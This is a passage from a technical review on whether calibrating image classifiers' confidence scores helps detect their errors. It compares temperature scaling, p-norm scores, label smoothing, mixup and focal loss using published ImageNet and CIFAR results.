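One possible reason Zhu and colleagues saw no benefit is the number of classes. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet leave more room for reordering. In EfficientNet-B3, another ImageNet model, Cattelan and Silva found that the classes ranked 100th and lower together contributed twice as much to the softmax sum as the second-ranked class. A model with ten classes has no such tail. But class count can't be the whole explanation, because VGG16 and AlexNet have the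 same 1,000 classes and gain nothing.

The fitting objective matters more. In the tests by Cattelan and Silva, the temperature that gave the best ranking was generally between 0 and 1. Fitting on NLL makes the probabilities more realistic, which for an overconfident network requires a temperature above 1, outside the range that helps ranking. For an underconfident network, the best temperature is below 1 under both objectives, so calibration also improves ranking, though not by as much as it could. In the first three rows of the table, fitting on AURC gave a further improvement of 0.04 to 0.15.

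This would also explain the difference between the models. Guo and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-100 were overconfident, while Hekler and colleagues found that recent ImageNet models were underconfident. Cattelan and Silva found that models with many very high confidences tended to rank well already, and that those whose ranking was easy to improve tended to be underconfident. This contradicted their expectation that overconfidence causes poor ranking. The explanation based on whether T is above or below 1 is still an inference from these patterns. A direct test would check whether the fitted temperature is below 1 for each model whose ranking improves.

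Underconfidence can spoil a ranking through the long tail of unlikely classes. Take two inputs to a classifier with 1,000 classes:

- Input C has logits of 12 for the winner, 11 for the runner-up and 0 for the other 998 classes.
- Input D has a logit of 7 for the winner and 0 for the other 999 classes.

At T = 1 the confidence is 0.73 for C and only 0.52 for D, because the tiny probabilities of the other 999 classes in D add up to almost half. At T = 0.5 these tiny probabilities nearly vanish, and the confidences become 0.88 for C and 0.999 for D. If the network spreads leftover probability over classes that the image does not resemble, D is the safer answer and the lower temperature gives the better ranking. If the tiny probabilities reflect real uncertainty, the lower temperature makes the ranking worse. Determining which is true of a given network requires held-out labels.

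### Calibrators with parameters for every class

Temperature scaling has one parameter. Vector scaling has two per class, a factor that multiplies the class's logit and an offset that is added to it. Dirichlet calibration applies a full matrix, so the new score for "cat" can depend on the old scores of all other classes. It also adds a penalty to constrain the matrix.

Both methods can reorder predictions even when there are only two classes. Suppose vector scaling adds an offset of 1 to the cat logit. A photograph that the classifier labelled "cat" with a gap of 1 now has a gap of 2, and one that it labelled "dog" with a gap of 1.5 now has a gap of 0.5. If the classifier is more reliable when it predicts cats, the new order is better. However, these methods can also change the predictions themselves. A photograph labelled "dog" with a gap of 0.5 would be relabelled "cat".

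With many classes, it is hard to estimate all the parameters from limited data. For ImageNet, vector scaling has 2,000 parameters and a full matrix with offsets has about a million. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (Le-Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2024) shows that both vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration overfit the calibration set when there are many classes.

Isotonic regression and histogram binning are designed for yes-or-no events. The standard way to adapt them to many classes, one-versus-all, fits a separate calibrator for each class ("cat or not", "dog or not"). With 25,000 ImageNet images for calibration, each calibrator gets only 25 positive examples. Because the calibrators work independently, they can also change which class scores highest, and Le-Coz and colleagues report that accuracy often fell. Two predictions of different classes can also change places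 in the ranking even if no calibrator reverses two scores for its own class, which is another limit on the claim that isotonic regression preserves order.

Le-Coz and colleagues instead propose calibrating only the probability that the top prediction is right. They can then fit one calibrator to all 25,000 examples. It adjusts only the confidence of the class already chosen, so the predictions stay the same. Isotonic regression used this way affects the ranking only by creating ties.

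The proposal also changes how temperature scaling fits T. The usual NLL rewards a higher probability for the true class, which lowers the confidence of a wrong prediction only indirectly, because the probabilities must add up to one. The loss for the single event penalises high confidence in a wrong prediction directly, and this penalty has a stronger effect on T whenever that confidence is above 0.5. This can improve calibration, but T is still a single number, so the possible rankings of predictions by confidence are the same as before.

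The more flexible calibration methods did not rank predictions better. Rabanser and Papernot, summarising results from Le-Coz and colleagues, report that histogram binning, vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling consistently lowered AUROC. Le-Coz and colleagues also note from earlier work that modified versions of histogram binning calibrate better than scaling methods, so a user who chose a calibrator by ECE alone could easily end up with a worse error detector.

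### How much could a better order gain?

Even a perfect ranking by the true chance of being right leaves some errors undetected, so it helps to know how much of a selective classifier's shortfall comes from ranking. Rabanser and Papernot compare its accuracy with that of an oracle that accepts every right prediction before any wrong one. If a is the classifier's overall accuracy, the oracle's accuracy at coverage c is 1 as long as c is at most a, and a/c beyond that. The selective classification gap is

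Δ(c) = oracle accuracy at coverage c − actual accuracy at coverage c

They prove an upper bound on the gap with three terms, allow a fourth for sampling error, and add a fifth for practical imperfections:

Δ(c) ≤ ε_Bayes + ε_approx + ε_rank + ε_stat + ε_misc

- ε_Bayes is the label noise among the accepted inputs, which even the best possible classifier could not avoid.
- ε_approx is meant to express how far the classifier falls short of the best possible one on those inputs.
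- ε_rank is the ranking error, the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs.
- ε_stat is the sampling error of the measurement, which shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples.
- ε_misc covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

In the example of 1,000 predictions above, overall accuracy was 80%, so the oracle would be right every time at 75% coverage. Accuracy with Score 2 was 85%, a gap of 15 percentage points. The score that also took blur into account reached 93.3% at the same coverage, so 8.3 of the 15 points were ranking error. Assuming that only blur mattered, no other way of scoring the same predictions could recover the remaining 6.7 points.

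The formula is more useful for identifying causes of the gap than for measuring how much each one contributes. As printed, the approximation term for two classes is not zero even for the best possible classifier, so the bound can be very loose. Rabanser and Papernot also say that order-preserving calibration reduces this term, but by their own definition the term depends only on the predicted classes and the set of accepted inputs, and such calibration changes neither. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this claim. For a fixed classifier, rescaling can affect the gap only by changing which inputs the system accepts.

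They tested this on CIFAR-100 with three networks: a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50. For each one they compared four sources of confidence:

- the plain softmax
- temperature scaling
- self-adaptive training, which replaces uncertain training labels as it goes along and adds an extra class for abstaining
- an ensemble that averages five networks with different random starting weights.

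They measured ECE and E-AURC. E-AURC is AURC minus its value for a perfect order, which equals the gap averaged over all coverages. Temperature scaling improved ECE for all three networks but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training slightly improved both, and the ensembles reduced the gap most. Rabanser and Papernot saw the same contrast in a smaller test of the language model Gemma 3 4B on multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling lowered ECE, but only the ensemble improved the ranking.

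The temperature scaling result agrees with that of Zhu and colleagues, on similar models. The other two comparisons are harder to interpret, because self-adaptive training and ensembles produce different classifiers that make different mistakes. Part of their advantage may come from better predictions rather than from a better ranking of the same predictions.

Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether a model's features contain information about its errors that its confidence score lacks. They trained a ResNet-18 on 80% of the training images and used the rest to train a small second network to predict the first one's errors from the features in its second-to-last layer. On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage over the model's own confidence grew substantially during training, both for the plain softmax and after temperature scaling. For self-adaptive training and the ensemble, it stayed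 near its starting level. On a harder task, recognising 196 models of car, the advantage grew substantially for every method except the ensemble. They plotted the change since the first epoch, so a flat line doesn't prove that the advantage was zero. In these networks, the features apparently contained information about errors that a single temperature could not add to the confidence score.

### Tuning the scores for ranking

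If the aim is to detect errors, the obvious alternative is to choose a transformation for its effect on ranking and disregard calibration. Fitting T on AURC already does this. Cattelan and Silva compared more than 20 such methods and found that the best one used no softmax at all. It takes the logits z of an input, subtracts their mean μ, and divides the largest result by a measure of their overall size:

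confidence = max(z − μ) / ‖z − μ‖ₚ, where ‖v‖ₚ = (Σⱼ |vⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The denominator, called the p-norm, works rather like a temperature that varies by input. Its single parameter, p, controls how strongly the largest values dominate the sum. Cattelan and Silva tried every whole number from 0 to 10 and kept the one with the lowest AURC on held-out data. For most models that needed tuning, the best value was 5 or 6.

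For inputs C and D above, p = 5 gives scores of about 0.905 and 1.000, so D now ranks first. The 999 remote classes have logits close to the mean, and raising these small values to the fifth power makes their contribution to the sum negligible. The softmax also gives each of these classes little weight, but there are so many that the weights add up. A low temperature can also suppress the remote classes, but it may suppress some plausible alternatives as well.

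Tuning p improved EfficientNet-V2-XL the most. It is one of the more accurate models in the collection, but with the plain softmax its error rate among accepted images never fell below 5%, and at low coverage the error rate rose as the system became more selective. After tuning p, it reached 2% error at 55.3% coverage. Its normalised AURC fell from 0.440 to 0.169 and its AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.874, without any change to its weights or predictions.

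Of the 84 models, 58 gained noticeably from this kind of tuning. For the other 26, the plain softmax was about as good as any alternative, and for some of them the p-norm was worse, raising normalised AURC from 0.184 to 0.202 on VGG16. Cattelan and Silva recommend reverting to the softmax whenever held-out data show no gain. Fewer than 500 labelled images, less than one per class, were enough for the tuning to come close to the best result on ImageNet.

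The benefit also held when the images were corrupted. A ResNet-50 was 80.8% accurate on ordinary ImageNet images but 58.9% accurate on images with moderate corruptions such as blur and noise. By abstaining on some of the corrupted images, the network could get back to 80.8% accuracy on the rest. It could then answer 52.3% of the corrupted images with the plain softmax and 58.6% with the p-norm, with p fitted only on clean images.

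After tuning, the models that had ranked their errors badly were about as good as others of similar accuracy. Accuracy then almost completely determined which model had the better AURC. Cattelan and Silva conclude that a more accurate classifier need not be worse at selective classification, although it could appear so before tuning. They have not established why so many networks needed tuning, but they suspect training techniques that soften the labels, such as label smoothing and mixup.

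Their figures also show how far calibration and ranking can diverge in a trained model. The gains below are averages over all 84 models. Gains under 0.01 and all losses count as zero, because a user could keep the plain softmax in those cases.

| Method | ECE | Average gain in normalised AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.131 | 0 |
| T fitted on NLL | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| T fitted on AURC | 0.104 | 0.058 |
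| p-norm followed by softmax | 0.108 | 0.068 |

Among the three tuned methods, the temperature fitted on NLL gives by far the best calibration and the smallest gain in ranking. The p-norm without the softmax has a slightly larger ranking gain (0.069), but its output is not a probability.

Users who need both properties can first choose the score that ranks best on held-out data, then fit a strictly increasing curve that turns this score into a probability of being right without changing the ranking.

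## What happens when a model is trained to be better calibrated?

Training a model to be better calibrated usually lowers its ECE, but often makes its confidence scores worse at separating right predictions from wrong ones. Unlike rescaling, which adjusts a finished network's outputs, training changes the network itself and can reorder its predictions by confidence much more freely. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the damage ranged from negligible to severe. Label smoothing gave the worst results, cutting one network's AUROC from 90.76% to 81.89%.

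### How training can lower confidence

Standard training gives the true class a label of 1 and every other class a label of 0. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. This loss keeps falling as p rises, so training pushes confidence up even on images that the network already classifies correctly. Each method below weakens this effect. The settings are those of Zhu and colleagues.

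**Label smoothing** moves a small share ε of the label from the true class to the others. With ε = 0.05 and ten classes, a photo of a cat gets a target of 0.95 for "cat" and about 0.006 for each other class. The loss is lowest when the outputs match these numbers, so a network that outputs 0.99 for "cat" can lower its loss by becoming less confident.

**Mixup** blends pairs of training images and blends their labels in the same proportion:

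x̃ = λxₐ + (1 − λ)x_b, ỹ = λyₐ + (1 − λ)y_b

An image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog". The proportion λ comes from a Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution, which favours values near 0 and 1, so about two thirds of the blends are more than 90% one image. The remaining third have labels well short of certainty, and the network learns to give intermediate probabilities to images that lie between classes.

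**Focal loss** multiplies the usual loss by a factor that shrinks as the network becomes confident in the true class:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ · log p

With γ = 3, the factor is 0.125 at p = 0.5 and only 0.001 at p = 0.9, so raising p further reduces the loss very little. The output that minimises focal loss can differ from the true probability. For example, if one class in a two-class problem has a true probability of 0.90, the average loss is lowest at an output of about 0.65.

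**Confidence penalties** add a term to the loss. The L1 penalty is 0.01 times the sum of the absolute logits. For the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 from the first example, the penalty is 0.031. Doubling those logits raised the confidence from 0.66 to 0.86, and it also doubles the penalty. Another method, class-wise self-knowledge distillation (CS-KD), penalises differences between the predictions for two images of the same class. This discourages the network from assigning high confidence to one image of a cat and low confidence to another.

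None of these losses has a term that compares a right prediction with a wrong one. Any effect on failure detection is a by-product.

### The tests by Zhu and colleagues

Zhu and colleagues trained four networks (ResNet110, WideResNet, DenseNet and the more recent ConvMixer) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with and without each method. They ran every experiment three times and reported the mean and standard deviation.

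They used six metrics, including AUROC, AURC and E-AURC, the part of AURC that comes from imperfect ranking. The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) comes from a threshold that accepts 95% of the right predictions, and is the share of wrong predictions that also pass. The last two metrics are areas under precision-recall curves. AUPR-Success treats the right predictions as the cases to find, and AUPR-Error treats the mistakes as the cases to find. These are the results for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, with AURC and E-AURC multiplied by 1,000 and the rest in percent:

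| Training | AUROC ↑ | AURC ↓ | E-AURC ↓ | FPR95 ↓ | AUPR-Success ↑ | AUPR-Error ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.76 | 9.94 | 7.94 | 45.01 | 99.16 | 43.66 |
| Mixup | 86.93 | 15.05 | 13.31 | 41.18 | 98.60 | 43.19 |
| Label smoothing | 81.89 | 24.50 | 22.57 | 44.76 | 97.63 | 39.57 |
| Focal loss | 90.70 | 10.70 | 8.30 | 45.85 | 99.12 | 44.32 |
| CS-KD | 85.89 | 18.02 | 15.81 | 43.98 | 98.33 | 41.17 |
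| L1 penalty | 87.19 | 14.21 | 12.11 | 45.71 | 98.72 | 41.93 |

Label smoothing more than doubled AURC. Since E-AURC rose by the same amount, the increase came from a worse ranking of predictions by confidence, not from more errors. AUROC fell by 8.87 points with label smoothing and 3.83 points with mixup, much more than the standard deviations over the three runs (1.64 and 0.98 points). The difference between focal loss and standard training is too small to mean anything.

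Mixup and focal loss both improved calibration, but the size of the improvement is a poor predictor of the effect on ranking. Mixup reduced ECE from 4.14% to 2.97% and clearly lowered AUROC, while focal loss reduced ECE further, to 1.60%, and left AUROC almost unchanged. On DenseNet, the two methods reached nearly the same ECE (1.39% with mixup and 1.36% with focal loss, down from 2.96%), but AUROC fell by 1.70 points with mixup and by 0.56 with focal loss.

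Zhu and colleagues also tested larger datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives AUROC in percent for a selection of their other tests:

| Dataset and network | Standard | Mixup | Label smoothing | Focal loss | CS-KD | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 93.24 | 91.18 | 85.30 | 91.86 | 88.13 | 91.08 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 92.87 | 91.17 | 84.45 | 92.31 | 88.02 | 91.40 |
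| CIFAR-10, ConvMixer | 92.02 | 90.25 | 86.01 | 91.32 | 88.02 | 88.35 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet110 | 85.00 | 84.03 | 82.85 | 84.22 | 83.98 | 82.73 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 87.75 | 87.47 | 86.76 | 86.89 | 86.98 | 86.21 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 86.46 | 86.26 | 85.32 | 85.62 | 86.20 | 85.46 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 86.22 | 85.55 | 83.74 | 85.07 | 82.97 | 85.96 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 86.52 | 86.34 | 85.73 | 84.90 | – | – |

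Standard training has the highest AUROC in every row, but the margins vary a lot. Label smoothing lowered AUROC by six to nine points on CIFAR-10 and by only one or two on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the methods also changes. Focal loss barely lowered AUROC for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 but was the worst of the three methods tested on ImageNet.

### Where mixup did better

On CIFAR-100, mixup improved AURC for three of the four networks, lowering it from 51.97 to 50.54 for WideResNet, from 67.41 to 64.84 for DenseNet, and from 76.96 to 70.87 for ConvMixer. However, E-AURC rose from 30.18 to 32.00 for WideResNet and from 35.82 to 37.06 for DenseNet. These two networks made fewer errors but ranked them slightly worse, and AURC reflects both effects. E-AURC fell along with AURC only for ConvMixer, from 41.20 to 39.38, and that drop is smaller than the spread between runs.

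Someone who cares only about the error rate among accepted answers may therefore still prefer mixup on CIFAR-100. The extra accuracy is a benefit, but it isn't evidence that better calibration helps to find errors.

Mixup also lowered the false positive rate at 95% recall for all four networks on CIFAR-10, and for ResNet110 and WideResNet on CIFAR-100. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct predictions also accepted 41.18% of the wrong ones, compared with 45.01% after standard training. Yet AUROC fell by 3.83 points. A drop that large is possible only if the mixup network does worse at some stricter thresholds, because more of its errors receive higher confidence than many of its correct predictions. Mixup can therefore work better for a system that rarely abstains and worse for one that answers only at very high confidence.

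### Underconfident right answers

Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to correct predictions losing too much confidence. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the average confidence of correct predictions during training was clearly lower with the calibration methods. After label smoothing, the confidence scores of correct and wrong predictions also overlapped more. They argue that these methods lower confidence on all images together and erase information about how difficult each image is. For example, after standard training, a network might give an easy cat image a confidence of 0.999 and a harder one 0.97. Training with a target of 0.95 for both draws them towards the same score.

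They also calculated ECE on right predictions alone, and it got worse with mixup and label smoothing even as the overall ECE improved. This is weaker evidence than the overlap in confidence between right and wrong predictions. The accuracy of right predictions is 100% by definition, so their ECE is one minus their average confidence. It rises whenever that average falls, even if all the scores fall together and stay in the same order.

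Zhu and colleagues also proposed a training method that improved both ECE and failure detection. They do not claim that lowering ECE must make failure detection worse.

### The 2024 extension

In a longer journal version, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, trained three of the networks again and added accuracy to the results. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the figures in percent were:

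| Training | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.30 | 90.13 |
| Mixup | 94.69 | 86.21 |
| Label smoothing | 93.86 | 81.41 |
| Focal loss | 93.87 | 90.66 |

Accuracy changed by less than half a point, too little to explain the large drops in AUROC. Focal loss did slightly better than standard training this time, which confirms that the two were about equal on this network.

The new runs also support the explanation that mixup improves AURC on CIFAR-100 by raising accuracy. With mixup, ResNet110's accuracy rose from 73.30% to 75.38% and its AURC improved from 89.05 to 87.39, but its E-AURC worsened from 49.71 to 53.38. Focal loss again showed that calibration can improve with little change in ranking. It cut DenseNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 8.00% to 1.35%, while AUROC moved only from 86.20% to 86.07%.

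The extension also tested methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which here are images of classes that the network never saw in training. These methods also made it harder to find ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-100, ResNet110's AUROC for telling right from wrong predictions fell from 84.91% to 79.56% with LogitNorm, a training method, and to 68.95% with ODIN, a score computed after training. Zhu and colleagues explain that the two tasks require rejecting different inputs. A system should reject images for which no class is very likely if it is to avoid mistakes, and images unlike the training data if it is to avoid unknown classes. For example, a photograph that could be a cat or a dog may closely resemble the training data but should still be rejected to avoid a mistake.

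They describe the harm from label smoothing as a rise in grouping loss, which is the variation in the true chance of being right among inputs with the same score. As evidence, they compare how many right and wrong predictions have a confidence near 0.95. Their description is plausible, but this comparison doesn't establish it, because some predictions with a score of 0.95 should be wrong even when the model is calibrated. To show grouping loss, they would need to find groups of images with the same score but different accuracies, as Perez-Lebel and colleagues did for other networks.

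### Why label smoothing damages the ranking

In principle, label smoothing should leave the ranking alone. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, use a version that mixes the label with an equal share for every class. If tₖ is the true probability of class k, the smoothed target is

(1 − α)tₖ + α/K

With α = 0.1 and ten classes, true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.82 and 0.55, which keeps their order. A network that matched these targets perfectly would therefore rank its predictions as well as before. The harm has to come from inputs that the network fits imperfectly, and Xia and colleagues look for its cause in the training gradients.

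Let zₖ be the logit for class k and pₖ the probability that the network gives it. The gradients of the standard loss and the smoothed loss are

∂L_standard/∂zₖ = pₖ − tₖ

∂L_smoothed/∂zₖ = pₖ − (1 − α)tₖ − α/K

Subtracting the first from the second leaves the effect of smoothing:

α(tₖ − 1/K)

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so a positive difference means that smoothing pushes the logit down compared with standard training. The part −α/K is the same for all classes and has no effect on the softmax. For the class with the largest logit, which is the prediction, tₖ is the probability q(x) that the prediction is right. The extra downward push on the largest logit is therefore

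α(q(x) − 1/K)

The push to lower confidence is strongest when the prediction is most likely to be right. Suppose the network has a confidence of 0.90 on each of two images, with α = 0.1 and ten classes. On the first image, it has a 95% chance of being right, so the push is 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.1) = 0.085. On the second, the chance is only 40%, so the push is 0.030. The prediction more likely to be right therefore loses confidence faster, even though it should end up ranked higher.

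Smoothing also changes the other logits, which can make the problem worse. If the runner-up class for the second image is actually the most likely one, with a true probability of 0.55, smoothing pushes its logit down by 0.045 but the top class's logit by only 0.030. The gap between them becomes larger than under standard training, so the network is more confident in a prediction that is probably wrong.

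This calculation compares the two losses at one moment in training, so it doesn't prove where training ends up or that the effect carries over to new images. Xia and colleagues therefore checked a trained ResNet-50 on images it had not seen. Among predictions with similar confidence, the largest logit tended to be higher for wrong predictions than for right ones after label smoothing, but was about the same for both after standard training. The formula predicts this pattern, although other causes may also contribute. It also accounts for their finding that more smoothing does more harm, since the push is proportional to α.

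### Results at larger scale

Xia and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer on ImageNet. They also trained a DeepLabV3+ network to assign a class to every pixel in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They changed only the amount of smoothing between runs and left out mixup, which would also have altered the labels.

Label smoothing made selective classification worse on both ImageNet and Cityscapes. It often reduced the error rate slightly when the network answered on all or nearly all inputs, but this advantage disappeared as the network abstained more often. To reach an error rate of 1% on ImageNet, every network trained with label smoothing had to abstain on almost all images. In one Cityscapes scene, the networks trained with and without smoothing both mistook part of a pavement for road. The network trained without smoothing was much less confident in this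 mistake, so a confidence threshold would have been more likely to catch it.

They then made the task harder by adding 50,889 sketches of the ImageNet classes to their 40,000 test photographs. The networks had trained only on photographs and fitted the sketches less well. From the combined set, each network answered the 10% of images on which it was most confident, or 9,088 images:

| Smoothing α | Photographs accepted | Errors among them | Sketches accepted | Errors among them | Overall error rate |
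|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,940 | 94 | 1,148 | 74 | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 | 1,666 | 296 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 6,808 | 225 | 2,280 | 549 | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 | 2,362 | 647 | 10.0% |

Even the mildest smoothing nearly tripled the number of accepted errors, though it lowered the error rate on the full combined set. Most of the additional errors were sketches. This is consistent with the idea that the harm comes from inputs the network fits badly, and it is a concern for any system that may receive unfamiliar data.

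### Undoing the damage after training

The damage is partly reversible. Xia and colleagues applied the p-norm score of Cattelan and Silva, which divides the largest logit by the overall size of the logits. The score greatly improved selective classification for the smoothed networks and had little effect on the others.

Their explanation again involves the largest logit. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so if we ignore the other classes, leading logits of 12 and 10 give the same confidence as 7 and 5. The p-norm score also depends on the size of the logits. With p = 5, it is 0.93 for the first pair and 0.97 for the second. In a smoothed network, errors tend to have higher logits than correct predictions at the same confidence, so the p-norm score ranks them lower. In a standard network, the size of the logits is only weakly related to errors once the confidence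 is known, so there is no lost ranking performance to recover.

This also supports Cattelan and Silva's suspicion that softened labels are why some accurate ImageNet classifiers rank their errors so badly. Xia and colleagues found that many of the underperforming models in that study and in the one by Galil and colleagues were trained with label smoothing. The technique is so common on ImageNet that papers don't always mention it, so someone who downloads a model for its accuracy may not know that label smoothing has made it worse at detecting its own errors. The link between label smoothing and poor error ranking in these two studies is an association across models that differ in many other ways, but the controlled experiments make the explanation credible.

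The gradient analysis doesn't cover mixup, but *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) gives a related account of how mixup affects calibration. When a network can't distinguish two similar blends with different labels, it has to compromise. Focal loss favours the softer label, standard loss tends towards the sharper one, and squared error balances the two. An uneven fit pulls the network's overall confidence to one side and reduces the benefit for calibration. A similar imbalance might disturb the ranking of errors, but the paper's argument is only about calibration.

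### Do these methods simply overcorrect?

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, dispute the pessimistic reading of the 2022 results. They argue that common calibration methods target only overconfidence and can leave a model underconfident. They say a method that addresses both problems can help failure detection "in certain tasks".

ECE can't reveal overcorrection because it ignores the sign of each gap. Ao and colleagues keep the sign:

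miscalibration score = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · (conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ))

A positive score means overconfidence and a negative score means underconfidence. Because the gaps can cancel, the score equals average confidence minus accuracy. For the nine cat, dog and toad predictions, the score is 0.716 − 0.667, or about +0.05, while their ECE is 0.104.

They tested a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet with a weighted version of this score that allows for differences between classes. The score was +6.4 after standard training, −5.1 with label smoothing and −5.4 with focal loss. ECE improved only from 3.77% to 3.07% and 3.10%, because the methods had largely replaced overconfidence with underconfidence. This agrees with the finding that correct predictions become underconfident. Overcorrection can't be the whole explanation, though. On CIFAR-10, where Zhu and colleagues saw label smoothing do the most harm, the smoothed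 network of Ao and colleagues was still overconfident on balance (+0.33), although the two groups used different networks.

The remedy that Ao and colleagues propose is a form of post-hoc recalibration. They start from an ordinary temperature T and adjust it for each class k:

Tₖ = T · (1 + γ · scoreₖ)

Here scoreₖ is the rescaled miscalibration score of the class, and γ is a number between −1 and 1 chosen by search. With a positive γ, overconfident classes get a higher temperature and underconfident classes a lower one. Class-wise temperatures sometimes improved calibration by a large amount. For a ConvMixer on ImageNet, ECE fell from 17.4% to 8.9% with temperature scaling and to 0.8% with class-wise temperatures. For the ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 3.77%, 1.40% and 1.05%.

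To test failure detection, they ranked predictions by entropy, a measure of how widely the probabilities spread over the classes. They removed the most uncertain predictions, as if referring them to an expert, and plotted the accuracy of the rest. On Tiny-ImageNet, only temperature scaling and the class-wise method beat the uncalibrated network. The class-wise method led temperature scaling most clearly when 15% to 40% of cases went to the expert. On ImageNet, a Swin Transformer had the highest accuracy of the models compared when no cases went to the expert. Without calibration, it lost that lead once 15% of cases had gone to the expert, but class-wise calibration kept it ahead up to 30%.

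These results are evidence against the broad claim that calibration can't help failure detection, but Zhu and colleagues did not make that claim. The results don't overturn the finding about training, and the Tiny-ImageNet curves reproduce it. The network trained with label smoothing was the most accurate when it answered every case, but it fell behind as soon as 5% of cases were removed.

It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from calibration. Like vector scaling, separate temperatures can reorder predictions of different classes, so the ranking might improve even if ECE did not. The tuning and test data also may not have been fully separate. Ao and colleagues split the 50,000 ImageNet test images equally between tuning and testing, but they also write that they "primarily utilize each dataset's test set" for fitting temperatures. Any overlap would make the gains look larger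 than a user could expect.

The most direct test would be to apply the class-wise correction to networks trained with label smoothing or focal loss and check whether their error ranking recovers. Ao and colleagues suggest combining their approach with those methods in future work.

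## Which methods improve both, and is calibration the cause?

Several training methods, including weight averaging, sharpness-aware training and correctness ranking loss, improve both calibration and failure detection. Better calibration probably doesn't cause the improvement in detection, since some of these methods also help networks rank their errors when calibration stays the same or gets worse.

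### A comparison of 523 classifiers

Galil and colleagues measured both properties in 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. The Spearman correlation between AUROC and ECE, which compares the models' order on the two measures and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.44. Lower ECE is better, so better-calibrated models tended to rank their errors better.

That tendency doesn't hold within every family of models. Among 33 ResNets the correlation was −0.74, but among 28 XCiTs, a type of vision transformer, it was +0.76. The XCiTs that ranked their errors best tended to be the worst calibrated.

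Size and accuracy don't predict calibration across the whole collection either. Both had a correlation of nearly zero with ECE, and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.03 with AUROC. Within single families the correlations are often strong, but they point in different directions. In this table, a positive number means that models with more parameters do better:

| Family | Models | Size and AUROC | Size and calibration |
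|---|---|---|---|
| DLA | 10 | 0.77 | −0.90 |
| Vision Transformers, best training recipes | 31 | 0.50 | −0.67 |
| XCiT | 28 | −0.79 | 0.94 |
| XCiT, distilled | 28 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| NFNet | 13 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 15 | −0.63 | −0.47 |

Larger DLA networks (a convolutional design) rank their errors better but are less well calibrated. Larger XCiTs are better calibrated but rank their errors worse. Larger NFNets do better on both measures, and larger EfficientNetV2 models do worse on both.

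Galil and colleagues don't explain why the signs differ. Architecture can't be the whole reason, because training XCiTs with distillation changed their correlation between size and AUROC from −0.79 to 0.35. For calibration, the difference may partly arise because ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. If larger models are more confident, extra size would improve ECE in an underconfident family and worsen it in an overconfident one. This is only a guess, and it wouldn't explain the changes in AUROC. Some families also contain very few models, so their correlations are uncertain.

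Distillation trains a "student" network to match the probabilities of a "teacher" network. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they were trained with distillation. Distillation almost always raised AUROC, and it improved both AUROC and ECE more than the other training techniques they compared, such as pretraining on a larger dataset. Students often did better than their teachers, even when the teacher was poor on both measures. However, when the teacher was a larger, unpruned version of the student, usually only one of the two measures improved.

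It is still unclear why distillation works so well. One possibility is that the student learns from the teacher's probabilities how hard each image is. A teacher might give 0.99 to an obvious cat and 0.70 to a doubtful one, whereas label smoothing softens both labels by the same amount.

One group of Vision Transformers beat all other models on both measures. The best, ViT-L/16-384, had an AUROC of 0.885 and could classify 47% of the ImageNet test images with 99% accuracy. No model outside the group could classify even 30% of the images at that accuracy. Vision Transformers that were trained differently did much worse, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the result.

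Galil and colleagues compared the training recipes and ruled out pretraining and advanced image augmentation as explanations, since one successful recipe used no pretraining and two used no advanced augmentation. Their table of settings shows that all three successful recipes used label smoothing of 0.1, so a smoothed network can still rank its errors well. This doesn't show that smoothing was harmless, because nobody trained the same networks without it. The only setting that distinguished all three from the other recipes was a batch size of 4,096, compared with 2,048 or less for the others. That difference may be too small to explain such a large gap.

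Even within this group, the best model depends on the measure. ViT-L/16-384 had the highest AUROC, but the much smaller ViT-T/16 was the best calibrated, with an ECE of 0.54%. Someone filtering out errors would choose ViT-L/16-384, while someone who needs to read confidence as a probability might choose ViT-T/16.

Comparing finished models can't show what causes what, because the models differ in data, design, training and accuracy all at once. Experiments that change only one part of the training are more informative.

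### Flat minima

Training moves a network's weights towards a minimum, where the loss is low. The minimum is flat if the loss stays low when the weights change slightly, and sharp if it rises steeply. Zhu and colleagues conjectured that flat minima would help failure detection. If a correct prediction stays the same after small changes in the weights, the winning class must have a large lead over the others. They expected this to widen the gap in confidence between right and wrong predictions.

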